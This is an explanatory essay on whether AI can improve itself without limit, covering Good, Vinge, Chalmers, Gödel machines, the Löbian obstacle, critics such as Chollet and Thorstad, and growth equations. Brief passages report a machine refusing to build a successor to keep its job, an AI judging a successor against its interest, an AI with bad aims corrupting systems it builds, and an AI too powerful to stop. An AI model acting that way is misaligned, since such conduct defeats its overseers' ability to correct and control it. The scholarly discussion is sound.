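# Can AI Improve Itself Without Limit? Singularitarian Arguments and the Idea of an Asymptote in Intelligence

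## What singularitarians claim about AI that improves itself

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, advances too fast for people to follow or predict. Singularitarians expect such a point to arrive, most of them through a feedback loop in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which are then better at designing the next ones. Such a loop could make AI's abilities rise without end, rise for a while and level off, or keep rising too slowly to count as a singularity. Which of these happens depends partly on the mathematics of feedback and partly on facts about research, computers and intelligence. Much of the disagreement also comes from people using "singularity" to refer to different claims.

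### Where the idea came from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind. The British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of a superhuman machine in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

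Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI theory, modelled this self-improvement loop mathematically in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In it, computers double in speed every two years, then take over the research that makes them faster. Their first doubling still takes two years, but the digital researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. In the model, infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of four years.

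Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and said he would be surprised if the first greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A human-like mind running very fast would be weakly superhuman, while strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

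In 1991 Mark Plus used the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. He was a member of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists formed around the magazine *Extropy*. By Eliezer Yudkowsky's later account, which the Alignment Forum quotes, Plus did little with the word, so Yudkowsky asked for ownership of it and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) applied the word to activists who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work "to that end". The Singularity had to be natural rather than mystical, and it had to happen to humanity as a whole, which excluded anyone hoping to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

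Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the same year, at first to hasten the singularity. Within months, concern that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent had changed the project's goal to making such a machine safe. Meanwhile, the meaning of "singularitarian" broadened again. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the discussion site Yudkowsky started, notes that some writers now apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity.

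The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in about 2045. He based his case on long-running exponential trends in computing and did not need a sudden break in them. In a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted the rival versions of the idea into three schools. Kurzweil's school expects technology to follow smooth, predictable curves. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. Good's, to which Yudkowsky belonged, expects a chain reaction in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky found that the mild versions of these ideas support one another and the strong versions conflict. For example,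 a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer speed to 2099 assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter researchers will not change the trend.

### The claims inside the argument

The chain reaction that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind is itself a bundle. It contains at least these claims about AI:

- Improvement: AI can help to make better AI.
- Acceleration: the gains speed up as the process goes on.
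- Headroom: no ceiling lies close above the present level.

An intelligence explosion that goes far beyond the human level requires all of these claims to be true, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The claim that AI can improve itself has the firmest evidence, but much of that evidence does not show that the improvement accelerates or has far to go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 research papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better at satisfying a fixed outside test and the gains level off, from an open-ended process in which the system also changes the test or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind. In one of the studies, nine language models redrafted literary translations in seven language pairs.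 Redrafting improved fluency, style and terminology, but did much less for faithfulness to the original. The models did improve their own work, but the result gives no reason to think that many more redrafts would produce an outstanding translation.

Even a larger effect might not keep speeding research up. If AI made research ten times faster and then held it at that speed, each year would bring what used to be ten years of progress, but the loop would cause no further speedup.

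Progress can accelerate without AI. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues attributed the acceleration of human history to a feedback loop in which agriculture feeds more people, more people means more brains at work, and the next technology comes sooner. They also predicted that progress would slow as it neared fundamental limits such as the speed of light, and they defined the Singularity as the moment when progress is fastest. On a graph, that moment is the steepest point of an S-curve, which climbs faster and faster and then flattens out. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that this was a definition with no argument attached, which seems fair. But it does show that some of the people among whom the word "Singularitarian" arose included a ceiling in the idea. If the ceiling were low, an AI improving itself could accelerate for a few months and stop slightly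 above the best human researchers.

Progress can also stop while physics still allows plenty of improvement. Vinge described such a case when he imagined how the Singularity might fail to come. Computer hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. The machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up".

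Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A laboratory's report that AI writes its software supports Improvement but is almost irrelevant to Headroom. A calculation that physics permits computers far more powerful than a brain supports Headroom, but doesn't establish whether or when anyone will build them.

### Two opposite meanings of "asymptotic"

An asymptote is a line that a curve gets closer and closer to. The line can be horizontal or vertical, so someone who calls AI progress "asymptotic" may mean that it will flatten out or that it will shoot up.

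The temperature of a cold drink left on a table approaches a horizontal asymptote. If the drink starts at 4 degrees in a 20-degree room and the difference halves every half hour, it warms to 12 degrees, then 16, then 18, but never passes 20. For AI, the asymptote would be a ceiling on capability.

A bouncing ping-pong ball can illustrate a vertical asymptote. If the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts four-fifths as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces fit into five seconds. The number of bounces per second passes every finite level before the five seconds are up. Mathematicians call such a point in time a singularity. Solomonoff's doublings give the same kind of sum, with one-half in place of four-fifths. A real ball comes to rest because very small bounces no longer fit this pattern.

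Singularitarians mostly expect the rule to fail for AI as well. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will literally reach infinity, and thinks the explosive curve may describe only one stretch of the process, after which some limit applies. Growth in a single technology could therefore follow the vertical asymptote for a time and then level off below the horizontal one. Kurzweil wrote in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* that growth rates would look vertical but "will still be finite". In Yudkowsky's 2007 account, the explosion surges to superintelligence "before it hits physical limits". Kurzweil did speculate, however, that a civilisation able to create and colonise other universes might exceed any finite level of intelligence.

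When singularitarians speak of improvement without limit, they usually mean that no limit will matter soon. The dispute is over where the limit lies. Ord lists several things that might set it: physics, the best possible chip, the neural-network approach, the supply of training data, or some flaw in the AI that began the process. He points out that an intelligence explosion could stall at any of these, well short of perfect reasoning.

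### Some terms

Capability means what an AI system can do, as scored on a stated measure. Every claim about capability needs to name its measure, because a system can improve a lot on one measure and very little on another.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI helping to make better AI, which then contributes more. Ord uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains diminish or accelerate. A company can therefore practise RSI without starting an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, RSI-driven growth of capability far beyond the human level, whether or not it ends at a ceiling. The generation time is how long one cycle of improvement takes. It may be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, months when it helps train a successor, and decades when the improvement requires a new way of manufacturing chips.

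"Compute" means computing power, which developers use to train and run AI models. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a system needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so developers can increase it by adding chips or finding better methods. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need quadruples its effective compute.

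Algorithmic efficiency is especially important to the singularitarian argument because better methods let a developer run more AI workers on the same chips. If a model needs half as much computation, its owner can run twice as many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could already support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

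METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here is how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a professional an hour. The model itself may need only minutes. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

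### Why the question is practical in 2026

Until recently, the argument about self-improving AI concerned machines that did not exist. Now AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it and does a growing share of their research. Chan and colleagues report that the AI share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still largely decide which problems deserve attention, which Chen and colleagues identify as the remaining bottleneck. Investors are funding self-improving AI despite this bottleneck. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue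 it, and OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the rival Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement.

Acceleration and Headroom affect how fast and how far AI might outrun human understanding. The scientists behind the warning from Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They are unsure that an intelligence explosion will happen. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they see, including scarce computing power and long training runs. They worry that defences often depend on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. People who take less and less part in the research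 could also lose the expertise they need to notice when it goes wrong.

Ord adds that faster research could make each new model a bigger jump from the last, so that society would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. An AI with bad aims could also corrupt every system it helped build. A ceiling on intelligence would limit how far this process went, but might not make it manageable. Even the constant tenfold speed-up, which involves no explosion, would give governments only one year to respond to a decade's worth of change.

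## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for the argument that singularitarians still use. Most of the paper concerns how a brain, or a machine modelled on one, might store and recall meaning. With one step written out that Good left to the reader, the argument goes like this:

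1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are close to being true by definition, so nearly everything depends on step 4, which Good left out. Even the first instance of step 4, which looks safe enough, assumes that the machine can still be improved. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people should be able to build a better one, but only if a better one is possible. A schoolchild can write a program that never loses at noughts and crosses, and the best programmer in the world can't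 write one that plays better. Good was therefore already relying on Headroom, the claim that no ceiling lies close above.

Good said little about how people would reach step 1. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but thought that for twice the cost its builders could probably have an ultraintelligent one. He gave no grounds for this guess, which is his only account of how people would get from human-level AI to an ultraintelligent machine.

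Good had read a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. In his most famous line, he said that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

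### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into three premises so that opponents could say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than any person. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

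For the first premise, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. He also argued that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to simulate closely.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning look extendible, because a programmer can nearly always improve a program, and can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.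 Chalmers expected that if people first made AI by a non-extendible method, it would help them find an extendible one.

The last premise contains Good's repeated step. Chalmers measured significant improvement by the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its makers, and claimed that every later system could make a successor better than itself by at least that much. This claim rests on what he called the proportionality thesis: if designers become more intelligent by some factor, the best systems they can design improve by at least the same factor. The gains compound, so with a factor of 1.1, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

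Chalmers thought the argument could work without a single quantity called intelligence. One ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, would be enough if other abilities people care about rise with it. Machines that are good at programming would create machines that are better at it, and these would also be better at, say, physics. Whether the other abilities would rise is an open question, and Chalmers listed the possibility that they wouldn't among the obstacles. For example, machines might become much better at programming without becoming better at making peace.

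### Gains that shrink

Even if each system builds a better one, it does not follow that growth is unlimited. Suppose one AI designs a successor that is better by one unit on some stated measure. The successor designs a machine that is better by half a unit, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine in the series builds a better one, forever, but the total gain never exceeds 2 units.

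Now suppose the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The third and fourth gains add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the eight after those, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last.

Good therefore needs an extra premise to conclude that intelligence can grow without limit. The gains must not shrink so fast that their total stays below a fixed level. The simplest way to guarantee this is to assume a minimum gain for every generation, as Chalmers does with his fixed unit of improvement.

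For an intelligence explosion, singularitarians need the gains to add up to something far beyond the human level in a short time. Growth without limit is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. If successive gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total grows without limit but takes 12,367 generations to pass 10. At one generation a month, that is about a thousand years, too slow for an explosion. Gains whose total has a ceiling can add up much faster. If each gain is 99% of the one before, the total can never exceed 100 times the first gain, but it passes half that ceiling in 69 generations. If the first gain were as large as the gap between an average scientist and a great one, the ceiling would hardly matter.

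Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, which are reasons why no ability might amplify itself for long. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these increases total about 21%. A machine 21% more intelligent than its makers would be useful, but not nearly as far above them as they are above a mouse.

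Chalmers responded by weakening the premise. The proportionality thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach AI++, perhaps a hundred. The argument then no longer requires endless gains, but someone still has to show that the gains hold up for a hundred generations. Chalmers added that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. This is fair, although Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast for a thousand years without reaching a human insight suggests that we shouldn't rely on speed alone.

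The other structural obstacles worried Chalmers less. Human intelligence might lie near the highest level possible, but it would be odd if evolution had happened to stop there. People might also fall below the level of intelligence needed to design something more intelligent than themselves. John von Neumann had considered a threshold of this kind in the 1940s. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones, and the process could then "become explosive". He never defined complexity precisely enough for anyone to calculate the threshold.

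Chalmers thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that someone chose not to cause it. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that making a successor was not in its interest. One AI+ that valued making better AI would be enough to overcome that reluctance, but only if it came first, because any others that already existed might stop it.

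### Can a designer recognise something better than itself?

Even an AI that doesn't fear being replaced might hold back from building a successor, because it might be unable to tell whether the successor would be an improvement. Good assumed that a designer able to build a better machine would also know when it had done so. Computer scientists and logicians have tried to work out what such knowledge would require.

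Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change will help. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility it should maximise, such as total future reward. The searcher goes through possible rewrites together with possible proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the program carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

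If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This prevents the machine from making a small improvement that would rule out a larger one. Schmidhuber proved that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal, given the axioms and resources it started with.

The machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove would help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite would help" could be one of them. A real machine would also run out of time or memory before finding many proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because he thought people couldn't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people often adopt improvements after a successful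 trial. His theorem also doesn't establish how many improvements there will be, and a Gödel machine that never finds a provable one keeps running its original program.

Another difficulty arises when the successor also makes decisions by proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better agents, which do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The first agent would like to know that its descendants will keep to its goals. Suppose it acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The first agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, because checking each action in advance would mean doing all the successor's thinking.

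Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, rules out this guarantee. It states that if a set of axioms proves "if this statement is provable from these axioms, then it is true", the axioms already prove the statement itself. So if the parent could prove the guarantee for every action, it could prove that every action is safe. Sound axioms can't prove that, because some actions are disastrous. The parent may be able to prove the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own, and each generation could prove less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. They found technical ways round it but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

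In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander (2020) proved a theorem about a similar loss in intelligence, using an unusual measure based on ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω+1, and so on. A sequence of ever-smaller ordinals must end after finitely many steps.

Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0, a program that prints only that program is a name for 1, and a program that prints the names of all the finite numbers is a name for ω. An AI's score is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose name it knows to be genuine. To get a high score, the AI has to keep inventing new ways of naming large ordinals, which Alexander argues takes creativity and an ability to generalise.

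Suppose an AI creates another, knows the child's code, and knows that the child is truthful, meaning that everything the child claims to know is true. The parent can use the code to write a program that prints every ordinal name the child would ever come up with. Because the child is truthful, all of those names are genuine, so the parent's program is a genuine name too. The ordinal it names is larger than any the child can name, and equals the child's score. The parent knows this name, so the parent's score must be higher. If each AI in a line creates the next under these conditions, the scores keep falling and the line must end.

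Alexander called this a Knight-Darwin law, after the biological principle that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he concluded that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

Even this may be too strong. As Alexander himself points out, the child can be faster than its parent and better at practical problems. The line of descendants can also be as long as anyone likes, since a parent that scores ω could have a child that scores a billion, which leaves room for up to a billion more generations. Two AIs can escape the theorem by writing a child together, with each keeping its part of the code secret from the other so that neither knows the whole program. An AI can also print an exact copy of itself, which is obviously just as capable,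 but by Alexander's reasoning it cannot know that the copy is truthful. The theorem limits what a parent can know for certain about its child, but doesn't comparably limit what the child can do.

### Testing instead of proof

A designer doesn't need to be certain that its creation is more capable than itself to conclude that it is. A mediocre chess player who writes a chess program can conclude that it plays better than they do just by counting its wins against grandmasters.

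Zhang and colleagues report that people who build self-improving systems now rely on tests instead of proofs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and test scores show which versions have improved. But the system depends on benchmarks and criteria that people wrote. Without outside feedback, language models that revise their own reasoning often make it worse, and one well-known method of self-criticism stops helping after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it is an improvement. Human engineers have no such procedure either, yet they still improve their programs. The rapid levelling-off is better evidence against today's self-improvement loops than the theorem is, though better tests might change it.

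A test may also measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), found that a coding agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict how much further it can improve itself. Their system therefore tries to judge a version by how well its descendants perform. This complicates Good's argument, because "better" has to mean the same thing at every step. If a machine were better at every task except producing good successors, the chain of improvement would stop there.

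Mistakes also accumulate. If a test is right 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of letting through at least one bad change in a hundred generations. A change that makes the system worse at its work will probably show up in later tests, and the designer can undo it, but a change in the system's goals might not affect its scores at all. Testing is therefore a better answer to doubts about whether capability can keep rising than to the worry behind the Löbian obstacle, that a descendant might have different goals.

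Evolution is the best reply to anyone who thinks a lesser mind can't produce a greater one, because evolution had no mind and eventually produced people. It varied organisms blindly, and the environment eliminated most of the results. Chalmers conceded that a sceptic might put this down to extraordinary luck or to a history too complicated to repeat, but he thought the argument stood unless someone could show that one of these was true. The argument does support the claim that a designer need not understand what it is making, but it gives no reason to expect fast or steady gains, since evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet to test its products on.

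### Does the environment do the work?

François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, thought singularitarians had overlooked how much intelligence depends on its surroundings. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always specialised for some body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would be of little use. He pointed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He also noted that most people with extremely high IQs do not have extraordinary achievements, and concluded that something other than brainpower must be holding them back. In his view, most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people. Civilisation as a whole therefore designs machines, and an AI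 slightly more intelligent than one engineer could not replace it.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every possible world, including worlds of pure noise, whereas the actual world has regularities that one good learner can exploit in many different places. Human brains evolved among people who made stone tools, yet they were capable of getting people to the moon. As for the environment, chimpanzees share the planet with people and have not built a civilisation. Differences in IQ among people are small compared with the difference between the species, so they may be a poor guide to what a much larger difference would do.

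Yudkowsky's argument about no free lunch is stronger than Chollet's, but Chollet's point about civilisation identifies a real gap in Good's reasoning. Good compared his machine with any single person, but organisations of thousands of people build AI, using equipment that millions of others helped to make. A machine could surpass each of its makers and still be worse at AI research than all of them together. Good's argument still works if the machine's owner can run enough copies of it, which could also read the same books as human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could run millions of expert-level AI researchers, which suggests that running enough copies would be possible.

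They would still need something to learn from. A month before Chollet's essay, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a program that became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself, without studying human games. This was possible because the rules of Go fully specify the game, so a computer can simulate it exactly. Nobody can simulate a chip factory that exactly, so an AI trying to improve chip manufacturing has to wait for results from a real one.

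### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The wait for the factory is one of five reasons for doubt that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he denies that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

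He first argues that sustained acceleration over such a range would be extraordinary, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. Growth that looks explosive often slows. In a well-known model from 1960, world population became infinite in 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. An AI may be better at finding ideas, but it can't replace the easy ones that have already been found. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms, are a further obstacle and have already slowed the improvement of chips.

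Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvements in performance.

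Thorstad then asks whether the arguments in favour are strong enough to outweigh all this. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing much. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so his success tells us little about later returns. It also isn't clear that his advantage was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything. These objections seem decisive against the example, though the thesis might still be true.

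Thorstad finds more argument to assess in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines the speed of an AI's progress as the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. In his explosive scenario, recalcitrance falls as the AI gets more intelligent. To support this, he imagines capacity doubling every 18 months under constant effort, roughly the rate at which computer hardware and software had been improving. But effort on chips had risen many times over, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was going up.

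Thorstad's reasons together make a strong case against assuming that the curve will keep steepening, but some are weaker than others. The comparison with chess depends on the scale. Ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, which grow about tenfold with every 400 points. The fishing argument shows that each discovery will take more effort than the last, but a developer that keeps adding AI researchers also has more effort available, so progress slows only if the effort required grows faster than the supply. And a bottleneck that held AI research to ten times its present speed would refute the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, but progress would still be very fast.

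Other sceptics have also disputed the runaway process without denying that machines would surpass people. Toby Walsh, for example, gave six arguments against it in a 2016 paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

Thorstad is largely interested in the consequences for AI safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that one AI would become so powerful so quickly that nobody could stop it. If growth is slower, rivals and governments have time to react, and the AI may never gain the extraordinary powers assumed in the argument. Thorstad adds that if the danger is also further off, people in the future may be better able to deal with it.

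Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply that the hypothesis has a weak and a strong version, and that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and a new mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a shorter philosophical assessment, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. This middle position seems the right response to Thorstad, because his arguments are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude, and much less growth than that could be dangerous.

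The model's main weak point is its assumption that doubling effective compute doubles AI research effort. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that copies of one AI have the same ideas and blind spots, and so are not worth as much as different people. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less talented people. The commenter accepted this for a few Avas, but expected a large company staffed entirely by them to produce a lot of groupthink.

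## Three shapes of growth: endless, levelling off, and infinite in finite time

Whether a thousand Avas are worth as much as a thousand different researchers may seem a minor question. But a small difference in how well extra research effort pays off can decide whether progress slows down, keeps a steady pace or runs away. An equation makes this easier to see. Let A be an AI system's capability on some stated measure, such as algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that it improves at the rate

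dA/dt = kAʳ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much the speed depends on the current level of A. If r is 0, the level doesn't affect the speed, so there is no feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

### What the exponent does

Unless r is exactly 1, the solution is

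A¹⁻ʳ = A₀¹⁻ʳ + (1 − r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level and t is the time since the start. When r is below 1, A rises forever but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Even if r is −1, so that doubling A halves the speed, A grows roughly like the square root of time and eventually passes every level.

When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, following the formula A = A₀eᵏᵗ, and every doubling takes the same time.

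When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The exponent 1 − r is now negative, so the solution describes 1/Aʳ⁻¹, which falls at a constant speed and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀ʳ⁻¹)

A has to become infinite for 1/Aʳ⁻¹ to reach zero, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves more generally that a quantity that always grows at least as fast as this equation requires becomes infinite by t*.

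In the table below, A always starts at 1 and at first rises by 10% a year, so k is 0.1.

| r | A after t years | Years to reach 100 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t/10 | 990 | straight line |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/20)² | 180 | endless, with falling percentage growth |
| 1 | e^(t/10) | 46 | exponential |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/100)¹⁰ | 37 | infinite at year 100 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t/10) | 9.9 | infinite at year 10 |

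The curve for an exponent of 1.1 becomes infinite in finite time and the curve for 1 never does, yet they reach 100 only nine years apart. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, recalled his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. When he moved the exponent closer to 1, the singularity came later, but it disappeared only when the exponent was exactly 1.

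### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of self-improving AI often start from the work of the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for the growth of ideas. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is therefore below 1, so A's percentage growth falls if L stays fixed. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to exponential population growth.

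AI could remove the need for population growth. If A is the efficiency of AI researchers, then L, the number of them that the same chips can run, rises in proportion to A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. The curve therefore has a singularity if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2; with the values swapped, it is 0.8. The ratio λ/β, one measure of the returns to research that researchers often call r, passes 1 exactly when the exponent does.

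Ord points out that this models a growing workforce, not increasingly intelligent workers. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since an AI that can make itself cheaper to run could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Human population may already have grown in something like this way. The economist Michael Kremer modelled a loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The resulting exponent is 2, as it is in the 1960 forecast of an infinite world population in 2026. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes that several researchers had found that such a curve fit world population well, but that it stopped fitting after about 1970. This was because people were having fewer children, which the equation left out, and not because food had run out.

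### Adding a ceiling

To give a curve a ceiling, modellers subtract a term that starts out tiny but grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth, this gives

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term hardly matters. When A reaches half of K, the term cancels half of the growth, and from then on A rises more and more slowly. The result is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Sandberg suggests one reason why knowledge might follow it: there may be only so many useful facts about nature, and the more of them people know, the harder it is to find another.

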